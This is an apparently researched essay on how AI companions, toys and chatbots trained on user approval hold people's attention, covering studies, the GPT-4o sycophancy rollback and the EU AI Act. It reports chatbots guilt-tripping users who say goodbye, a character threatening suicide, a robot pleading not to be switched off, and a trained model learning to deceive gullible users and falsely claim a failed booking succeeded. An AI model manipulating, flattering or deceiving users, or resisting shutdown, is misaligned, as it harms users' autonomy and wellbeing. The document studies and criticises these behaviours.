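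These participants read one line from a fictional app, so their answers are a poor guide to how many of Replika's customers would cancel. The differences between the tactics are more informative. "I need you" annoyed people a lot and kept them only slightly longer, whereas "one more thing" kept them the longest and had no apparent drawback. A company that tried all five tactics on its customers and kept whichever added minutes without adding cancellations would end up with "one more thing", even if nobody there had thought about curiosity.

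People rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. Harvard VPAL reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive a manipulative intention. This suggests that warning people about the tactic would partly protect them, though it would do less for someone who stays to avoid being rude.

### Months with a companion

The people who met Jessie were members of the public, and most presumably had no companion of their own. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, usually for several months. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chatbot conversations.

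One woman used Replika while she studied for an exam and decided afterwards to delete it. She said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

When a man complained to ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman's companion on an app called Maoxiang asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and never accepted her answer when she swore that she did. She suspected that his unprompted messages were partly the platform trying to get her to chat, but she also thought he might need company more than she did.

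These accounts suggest that the experiments don't rule out guilt as a reason people keep talking. De Freitas and his co-authors had expected guilt to be weak in a single short conversation, because people mostly feel it towards those they are close to. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt obliged to look after their companions, much as children did with their Tamagotchis.

The companions also messaged people to draw them back after they had left. When one woman visited her boyfriend in another city, her Character.ai companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else. She had already started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" when talking to it, because it reacted a little better to that.

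Most of what Chen and Hiniker found was gentler. Participants said that their companions ended each message with a question. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had simulated users talk to Replika. It found that curiosity was the emotion Replika expressed most often, and suggests that this keeps people talking. Asking questions is not very objectionable by itself, since good listeners do it too. It becomes objectionable when a question follows the user's goodbye, because the user then has to ignore it to leave.

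The worst case involved a character on Character.ai that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel. He told the woman dating him that her dress would attract attention and that she should change. When she tried to end the relationship, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but it frightened her so much that she is scared to try another such relationship. The husband in Klenk's example, who threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his cooking, could carry out his threat, but the character couldn't.

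Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online forums and contacted some who had already written publicly about their relationships, so their study can't show how common any of this is. Companions also aren't always hard to give up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. That counts against calling these apps inherently addictive, although people assigned a companion may become less attached than people who seek one out.

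### A robot that asked to stay on

Closing an app doesn't change the companion, but people can also switch a machine off. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would switch off a robot that objected, in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* They used Nao, the small humanoid that Dutch researchers later introduced to children.

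Each of 85 people spent time with the robot, Nao, which behaved either sociably or like a plain machine. The researchers then let them choose whether to switch it off. Nao stayed silent with about half of them and pleaded with the other 43 to leave it on. Of those 43, 13 left it on.

ZME Science reports some of their reasons. Six people said they didn't want to act against the robot's will, and three thought it had free will. A 21-year-old man said he would have felt guilty doing something to it that it didn't want.

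People hesitated longest when Nao had behaved like a machine and then suddenly objected, not when it had been friendly. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed. Like the hint from Jessie, the plea worked without much prior friendship.

Some people gave guilt as a reason for not switching Nao off, but guilt did not explain how long people stayed with Jessie. That may be because switching a robot off is something you do to it, whereas leaving a chatbot only means doing something else. The roboticist Christoph Bartneck says in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* that people hesitate particularly if the robot would lose its memory or personality. Someone deleting a companion app after a year may hesitate for the same reason, even if she had closed it every night without hesitating.

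Bartneck had run a similar experiment in 2007 with a talking robot that looked like a cat. It also begged not to be switched off, but a scientist insisted that people do it, and everyone eventually did. Nao's plea was also easier to grant than a companion app's, since people gave up nothing by leaving the robot on and didn't have to stay and talk to it.

### Toys that would be sad

Toy makers have started to put the same kind of chatbot into toys for young children. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four of these toys for the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. They were a teddy bear called Kumma, Curio's toy Grok, and two robots, Robot MINI and Miko 3. When the testers said they had to go, two of the toys "at times discouraged us from leaving". Moneywise quotes Miko 3 as telling a tester, "I would feel very sad if you went away".

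"At times" could mean twice or twenty times. The testers were adults playing a child, so the test doesn't show whether a four-year-old would stay. The test was much less systematic than the audit of the companion apps, but it was enough to show that a toy on sale for children can produce such a sentence.

The sentence is more worrying from a toy than from Replika because the toy's listeners are children. The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* cites Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early brain development, as saying that young children don't have the concepts to understand what an AI companion is. The eight-year-olds in the Netherlands mostly accepted that Nao had no feelings, but an experimenter had repeatedly told them so, whereas Miko 3 told its listener the opposite.

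Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also tested AI toys and concluded that they create emotional attachment "by design". It recommends against them for children aged five and under. In its poll, 22 per cent of parents wanted such toys to be companions for their children, while 56 per cent explicitly did not. A parent who buys one to answer a child's questions hasn't agreed to let it plead with the child to keep playing at bedtime.

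According to The National (2025), PIRG argued in a later report that companies should neither design nor market AI toys as emotional companions for children. That would rule out much more than Miko's displays of sadness, which a manufacturer could remove by having the toy say goodnight instead.

### Judging the replies

The four accounts of manipulation differ on these replies. "You're leaving already?" is the mildest. Friends often say it when someone leaves, and the person leaving could take it as a compliment. It is slightly false when a chatbot says it after four messages, since the chatbot and the user weren't getting to know each other, but few users would be deceived.

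The case for calling "I need you" manipulative is strongest on the trickery account. A user who believes the plea has a false belief, and if she feels guilty about going to bed, her guilt doesn't fit the situation, because the chatbot will not miss her. Unlike Kismet's sad face, the plea need not correspond to anything like a drive. The case is much weaker on the hidden-influence account, because the plea is made openly, like a teenager's nagging for a new phone.

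Both accounts would count "one more thing" as manipulation, because it leads people to think that the chatbot has something to tell them and works less well on people who see what it is for. It would therefore be the clearest case of manipulation in the study. But people who read it in the third experiment were no more inclined to quit the app or sue its maker than people who read a neutral goodbye, so a regulator who relied on complaints would miss it.

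The pressure account explains the polite answers. Many of Jessie's visitors kept answering so as not to be rude, like the patient who takes a drug because refusing his doctor would be awkward. The pressure was weak, as they could leave by pressing a button and most said again that they were going. It is presumably stronger for the woman who had to swear her love every morning. The reply about grabbing the user's arm is harder to classify, because it describes force but nobody can hold a person's arm through a phone. It drew more objections than any other reply, though polite answers were still more common. The researchers counted angry messages as engagement, just like friendly ones.

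On Klenk's carelessness account, whether these replies are manipulative depends on how the company came to use them. A company was careless in his sense if it chose them because they lengthened conversations, without considering what they told the user. Arguably, a company was also careless if it released a chatbot to lonely people without checking how the chatbot replied when they said goodbye.

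### Whether anyone intended it

In the laboratory, Horstmann and colleagues deliberately had Nao plead, and De Freitas and colleagues had Jessie beg, to find out what people would do. Nobody has shown a comparable intention behind the apps or the toys.

People infer an intention from the companies' interests. Chen and Hiniker call what they found "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to look after relationships, for the product's benefit and at the user's expense. The companies do have an interest in keeping users, since they earn more from customers who stay. But conversations and interviews show only what the software wrote and how people took it, and the same words could have come about in several ways.

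A company may have instructed its chatbot to discourage people from leaving. It may have trained the chatbot on what kept earlier users talking, or on what they approved of. Or the chatbot may have learned the behaviour from human writing, where characters often protest when someone leaves, and nobody at the company checked. All of these, along with the user who wrote the character, could have contributed to the suicide threat. De Freitas and his co-authors say that they don't know how the behaviour arises or whether the designers are aware of how common it is.

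Flourish's clean record is the best evidence that a company can avoid these replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from it that such manipulation is "a design choice rather than an unavoidable feature" of AI companions. But the record doesn't show that the other five companies chose these replies.

Pepp and colleagues' test doesn't require an intention, but it does require that the chatbot's pleas be there partly because they keep people talking. A chatbot meets this requirement if it learned to plead because pleading kept its users in the conversation. If it merely copied the way people part in novels, it doesn't, at least until somebody at the company sees that the pleas work and leaves them in. Outsiders would need the chatbot's instructions and training records to tell how the pleas got there.

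The companies can find out more easily than anyone else, and they have had a reason to check since the working paper appeared in 2025. Whatever it knew before then, a company named in the audit that still lets its chatbot beg users to stay is in much the same position as Instagram in the second month. Checking takes little work, since the audit used only 200 goodbyes per app.

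## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A companion app could start pleading with its users without being told to, because its developer had trained it on replies that earlier users liked. The imagined version of Kismet that could learn came to show Anna a frightened face in much the same way. But it had only two regular visitors and a handful of faces to try, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and could try any sentence.

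### How approval becomes a habit

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it to imitate examples of good replies. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply gets a score called the reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company, which makes ChatGPT, combines several rewards, which reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

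Developers have usually paid people to judge chatbots' replies, but users also judge them for free by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Training on users' ratings also suits a company that wants satisfied customers, and it can tailor replies to each person's tastes.

Suppose a user named Leo tells a chatbot at midnight that his manager has ignored him again and that he is going to resign in the morning. He has no savings and no other job. The chatbot can praise his courage and offer to draft his resignation letter, or it can sympathise and ask what he will live on. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people in Leo's position would give the first reply a thumbs-up, and 60 per cent would do the same for the second.

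At first the chatbot offers encouragement in 10 of every 100 replies and asks a question in the other 90. Users give a thumbs-up to 8 of the encouraging replies and 54 of the questions, so encouragement makes up 8 of the 62 approved replies, or 13 per cent. The developer keeps the approved replies and trains the model to write more like them. The retrained chatbot therefore encourages people 13 per cent of the time, and the developer repeats the process.

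| Rounds of training | How often the chatbot encourages Leo to resign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 97% |

Most users liked the question too, and the chatbot stops asking it only because they liked the encouragement more. Nobody at the company has decided that people like Leo should resign, and the score doesn't depend on how he pays his rent.

### Finding the few who can be talked round

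Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration that such training can produce manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each round of conversations, repeating this until approval stopped rising.

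| What the simulated user wanted | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| To talk about a temptation, such as taking drugs | Support for giving in | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| To book a trip, using a tool that failed | No mention of the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of travelling |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The user trying it, since the simulation made this pleasant | Leave out the bad consequences |
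| An answer to a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers got similar results with larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters.

Most real people would not approve of a chatbot encouraging them to take drugs. So in the conversations about temptation, Williams and colleagues made only some users reward bad advice, and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, because other details in the conversation distinguished the two groups.

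An invented example shows why training on approval can lead a chatbot to give harmful encouragement only to gullible users. Suppose 2 per cent of users are gullible. Harmful encouragement pleases 90 per cent of the gullible users and 20 per cent of the others, while sensible advice pleases 40 per cent of the gullible users and 80 per cent of the others. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice has an approval rate of 79.2 per cent. If it switches to encouragement for the gullible users, the rate rises to 80.2 per cent. The training favours the switch, and the company sees a gain of one percentage point.

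Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful advice about temptations, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped claiming success and learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble detecting that as harmful.

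The usual tests for flattery and abusive language also missed most of the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

The researchers also had one version of the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, and sometimes wrote that it should deceive users for that purpose. This looks like evidence of intent, though Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its reply.

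The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify such users if they exist. It can't show how many there are, because the researchers decided that in advance. They also call the setting in which users try something harmful unrealistic.

### What real users approved of

Later evidence from real users partly supports these results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest and apparently sent what it wrote.

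Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Approval differed more when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Someone who still believes a falsehood doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Conversations in which people had acted against their values, or taken on judgments that weren't theirs, scored well below average, often because the users had come to regret what they did. One user regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and wrote, "it wasn't me".

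These ratings don't prove that users liked the harmful parts. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Developers seldom train on raw approval alone. They often train a second program, a preference model, to predict which replies people would choose, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts written to invite bad replies, choosing the replies it rated highest didn't much change how common harmful ones were. The preference model was therefore much less dangerous than the simulated thumbs ratings, but it wasn't a safeguard.

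### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. The update combined several intended improvements, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

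Leo's case shows how that can happen. Suppose experts score the two replies out of 100 by how well they serve him, giving encouragement 20 and the question about money 90. Users, scoring by how much they like each reply, give encouragement 80 and the question 60. If the reward gives equal weight to the experts' and users' scores, encouragement gets 50 and the question 75. If users' approval counts for 80 per cent of the reward, encouragement gets 68 and the question 66, so the training favours the reply the experts scored lower.

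Besides giving thumbs ratings, users chose between replies. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli, describes how ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side millions of times a day and how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals reportedly improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning.

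The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend people posted examples. In one that Fortune described, a user told GPT-4o that he felt like both a god and a prophet, and it responded enthusiastically. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

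Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave it to a small number of users. The test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The users seemed to like the update, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the favourable signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial with users was a weak check because it again measured whether people liked the replies, and the model had just been given extra training to produce replies that people liked.

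The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, gives a less innocent account. It reports that the company favoured this update, known internally as "HH", because people who tried it came back more often, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned against releasing it. In both accounts, some staff had doubts, but the company gave more weight to the numbers.

### Flattery and manipulation

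Flattery is praise or agreement given to please, whether or not it is deserved. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the chatbot equivalent, usually called sycophancy, as single-minded pursuit of human approval. If a man asks ChatGPT about his poem, reads that it is a masterpiece, laughs and closes the app, ChatGPT has flattered him but hardly influenced anything he does.

A chatbot can also manipulate users without flattering them. The booking chatbot learned to ask about the weather in New York because users who gave up on the trip didn't mark the chatbot down for the failed booking.

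Flattery is more likely to manipulate someone who is making a decision. Leo can see that the chatbot is encouraging him, but not that it does so because people in his position pressed a button to approve such replies. If he resigns because he now feels sure that things will work out, his situation doesn't justify his confidence. The trickery account also requires that someone was trying to mislead him, and perhaps nobody was. Pepp and colleagues' test, which doesn't require intention, handles the case better, since the chatbot encourages Leo because encouragement pleased people, and it may please them by bypassing their doubts.

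There is some evidence that flattery changes what people do. Sharma and colleagues summarise a study of real conflicts between people, in which Cheng and others found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair the relationship. A friend who always takes your side can have the same effect, but that friend may also know the other person.

OpenAI says that after the April update the model was not only flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Urging someone to act on impulse discourages her from thinking first, and OpenAI believes the reward for approval probably made the behaviour worse. The update seems to have been manipulative, by Pepp and colleagues' test, towards the users it urged to act. On Klenk's account, OpenAI was careless in choosing a reward that counted a misleading reply as a success if the user liked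 it. In its favour, OpenAI combined this reward with others meant to check accuracy and safety, and it withdrew the update quickly.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. A few days later, it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well.

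OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, went further: "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

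OpenAI says in the same statement that it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first, and who kept coming back after saying they would manage alone. Judged by daily visits, they would be among the most satisfied users. According to The Decoder, return rates had become the main measure of success at ChatGPT, which would mean that the company does more than monitor them.

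When OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of users begged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. Offering a setting is more open than using a reward that makes the chatbot warmer without telling anyone. But users may still choose what appeals to them now rather than what they would want after a month.

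### Whether more time means more benefit

If people who spent longer with a chatbot were usually better off, a company that maximised that time would at least be helping them, even if it didn't intend to. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI that is often cited on this question. Before the April update, the researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

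People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, from about 1 minute for the lightest user to nearly 28 for the heaviest. Those who used it more ended the month worse off on all four measures. The coefficients in this table show how the final score changed with daily time, after adjusting for the starting score.

| Measure | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | +0.03 |
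| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | +0.10 |
| Compulsive or excessive use (1 to 5) | +0.04 |

This doesn't show that the extra time made anyone lonelier. The researchers assigned the voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and therefore talk to ChatGPT more, and her initial loneliness score wouldn't reflect the breakup. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

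In the randomised part, people talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed to the text version for 4.4, yet those with either voice finished less lonely and less dependent than those with text. A design that holds people longer therefore isn't always worse for them. But the comparison of outcomes adjusts for time spent, which the voice itself affected, so it is less reliable than an unadjusted one. The voices' advantage also shrank among heavy users.

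In a larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly the chatbot was. They had 2,028 British adults talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and assigned people to them at random. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user as a friend might. Another 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once.

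In the first session, people rated the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people with a warm version became sadder about the conversations ending and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues call this a separation of wanting from liking. About 23 per cent of all participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

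Warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being after the month. It improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over time. People assigned to talk about emotional matters finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics. Very warm versions put people off, and attachment was strongest with a moderately warm one. The researchers also rated 100 existing models, and typical ones from 2025 were closer to the moderately warm version than to the other four.

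These results are better evidence about causes than the correlations with time in the MIT trial, but they concern only a few minutes of use a day. The researchers fixed the number of sessions and people couldn't choose to talk for longer, so the study can't show what happens when people keep wanting to use a chatbot they no longer like.

Evidence about people who choose an AI companion for themselves is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which users of AI companions reported higher well-being, especially if they were lonely. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who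 used AI for company were less lonely than others, but that among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't rule out that loneliness caused the dependence.

A company that measured only how long people used its chatbot couldn't tell whether an hour of use came from someone who has nobody else to talk to and feels better for it, or from someone who has stopped answering her friends.

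### What else a company could reward

One alternative is to reward a person's considered preference, meaning what she would want after thinking over the relevant facts. Another is to reward satisfaction over a longer period. Suppose Leo's chatbot can now also encourage him to resign and then reassure him every day that he was right.

| What the chatbot does | Approval that night | Approval a month later |
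|---|---|---|
| Encourages Leo to resign | 80% | 30% |
| Asks what he will live on | 60% | 70% |
| Encourages him, then reassures him daily | 80% | 75% |

If the company waits a month before asking Leo how satisfied he is, the question about money scores higher than encouragement alone. This is the advantage of using long-term satisfaction as a reward. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that it matters in practice, since ratings from a first session overstated how much people would like a warm chatbot later. But encouragement followed by reassurance scores higher still, because the longer period gives the chatbot time to change how Leo judges his decision. Similarly, the invented recommender gained from alarming people only when its score counted their later visits.

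Williams and colleagues expect that rewarding chatbots over longer periods will make manipulation more effective as training methods improve. They tried rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm than with one or two. In practice, it is also hard to tell which reply made Leo satisfied after a month, because many other things happen to him in that time, and people who gave up on the chatbot aren't there to be asked whether they were satisfied.

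Going by Leo's considered preferences would rule out the daily reassurance, because he presumably wouldn't approve of it if he understood what it was doing. But a feedback button can't record what he would think if he understood. A company could tell him how the chatbot works and ask again, or ask in advance what he wants from it, much as Carroll and colleagues suggested asking people how many hours to give Facebook. The regretted messages in Sharma's study show that later judgments can correct earlier ones. This method is limited, though, because the people who held false beliefs still approved. Someone else would have to supply the facts, and a company that discounts what Leo says because it thinks he is misinformed is making a judgment he may want to make himself.

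A cap on contact avoids these problems because nobody has to find out what Leo wants. Kismet had a similar limit, though it applied mostly to how close and how vigorous people were. A chatbot could stop after an hour, or the company could stop rewarding anything that happened after the first twenty minutes. With the second method, Leo could keep talking, but the company would gain nothing by keeping him.

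A daily time limit is hard to set. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, so a one-hour limit would have affected almost nobody there. A much lower limit would cut off a student halfway through an essay. Some people in Sharma's study were in acute distress, and some worried about reaching their message limit, so a chatbot that stopped responding could harm someone during a crisis. OpenAI's reminder to take a break avoids this by leaving the choice to the user, but it only restrains people who are willing to stop.

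A cap also does nothing about what the chatbot writes before the limit. Leo's conversation about resigning might take four minutes.

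## Laws on machines that hold people's attention

A company can choose what to reward its chatbot for unless a law restricts that choice. Legislators who want to restrict it must define "manipulation" in words that an engineer can follow and a court can apply. An early attempt, written before chatbots like Leo's existed, was about robots.

### The fourth principle of robotics

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to discuss robots. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the organisers gave participants little guidance and asked for no document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. They wrote five rules, which appeared online in 2011 and later in a journal as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016).

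These rules apply to the people who design, sell and use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which apply to the robots themselves. The group chose this approach because it regarded a robot as a tool for which some human being is always responsible. People can apply the rules without deciding whether Kismet was a manipulator.

The fourth rule has two versions. Under the semi-legal version, designers shouldn't make robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Under the version for the public, nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit such users.

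Boden and colleagues were thinking of something very like Yumel, the doll that begged for presents. They thought robot toys could comfort people who can't keep a pet, but that once people were attached to a toy, its manufacturer could claim the toy had needs and charge them for meeting those needs. They accepted that a robot may seem intelligent, as long as its owner can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is, and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They suggested bar codes or a public register for this.

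The rule seems to condemn Yumel's begging, at least when the owner was vulnerable. It is harder to apply to a robot that takes only a person's time, because the group's commentary mentions only money. The group didn't define "vulnerable", and they admit that this rule was the hardest of the five to express. A critique, *Vulnerable users* (2017), questions whether the rule is right about what robots are and how people relate to them. The group never intended the rules to be legally binding, though a British standard on robot ethics later incorporated them.

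### Four conditions for a ban

The bans in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain the bans with examples but aren't binding. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the system for enforcing the bans as highly fragmented.

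Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation by an AI system if four conditions hold together:

- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
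- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose Sofia, who lives alone in Lisbon, says goodnight to her companion app at eleven every evening. It replies that it needs her, and she usually stays another twenty minutes. The company sells the app in the EU, which meets the first condition.

The plea isn't subliminal, because Sofia can read it. But it may be deceptive, since the European Commission counts presenting false information to influence people as a deceptive technique, and a chatbot doesn't need anyone. The plea may also be purposefully manipulative, which the Commission takes to mean that it is designed to influence people, or objectively aims to, in a way that undermines their free choice. A technique can qualify even if people notice it, as long as they can't control or resist it. The Act therefore covers some cases that the hidden-influence account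 leaves out, although the guidelines also describe manipulation as covert "in most cases".

It is less clear that the plea distorts Sofia's behaviour. She would have gone to bed at eleven without it, so it changed her decision. But the Commission requires a substantial impairment, and she could have closed the app. In the farewell study, all five of Jessie's lines kept people chatting for longer, but most of those who carried on repeated that they were leaving, which suggests they could still decide for themselves. In Sofia's favour, the Commission thinks an informed decision requires some understanding of how the system may affect one's behaviour, and she may not know that such pleas lengthen conversations.

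Authorities will usually ask how a technique affects an average person in the group it targets. If the system tailors its influence to one person, they may ask how it affects that person. They can act before the technique has worked, because a likely effect is enough.

### Children, older people and the lonely

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because the European Commission thinks these people are already less able to make one.

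Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, since anyone may be lonely. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) may still cover exploiting lonely people, so Sofia would have to rely on that ban and meet its stricter conditions. This is awkward for a law about companion apps, whose makers advertise to lonely people.

A small child would have a better case, because one of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotions with children in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and "manipulates engagement time". Miko 3, the toy robot that told a tester it would feel very sad if she went away, might fit that description. But the authorities would still need evidence that such talk was likely to do children serious harm. The PIRG testers were adults, so their tests didn't show how it affects children.

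Margaret's dementia would bring her within Article 5(1)(b) as well. But the Commission says it doesn't object to assistive robots in general, and nothing suggests that an afternoon with Paro does her significant harm. The guidelines even allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They list it among manipulative systems that do no significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. The Commission accepts that the chatbot manipulates people, and permits it because of the benefit. That seems right, for the same reasons as in Margaret's case.

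The Commission says that a language course with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if its users understand what it does and freely agree to it.

### Influence that nobody intended

Because the Act covers systems that have the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, Sofia doesn't have to show that somebody, or perhaps the software itself, was trying to distort hers. A court can apply those words without deciding whether manipulation requires an intention.

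The European Commission writes that the ban covers AI systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because the people whose feedback trains it rate them highly. A companion app could have learned to plead from either source, and Sofia doesn't have to find out which.

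The word "purposefully" fits badly with this reading. The Commission deals with this by looking at a technique's objective aim, which no one needs to have intended. It also exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

Companies aren't responsible for every effect their software has. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. Even though the provider meant to make people healthier, the ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and come to serious harm, and did nothing to prevent it. This focus on foresight and precautions is close to Baron's idea of recklessness and Klenk's idea of carelessness. A company whose app appeared in the farewell audit can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the pleas, but it could still claim that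 it didn't foresee serious harm.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* is more pessimistic about what anyone could prove. It discusses a Belgian man, already very anxious about the environment, who talked intensively with a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks and then killed himself. Eliza had told him they would live together in heaven. His widow says he would still be alive if he had not had those conversations.

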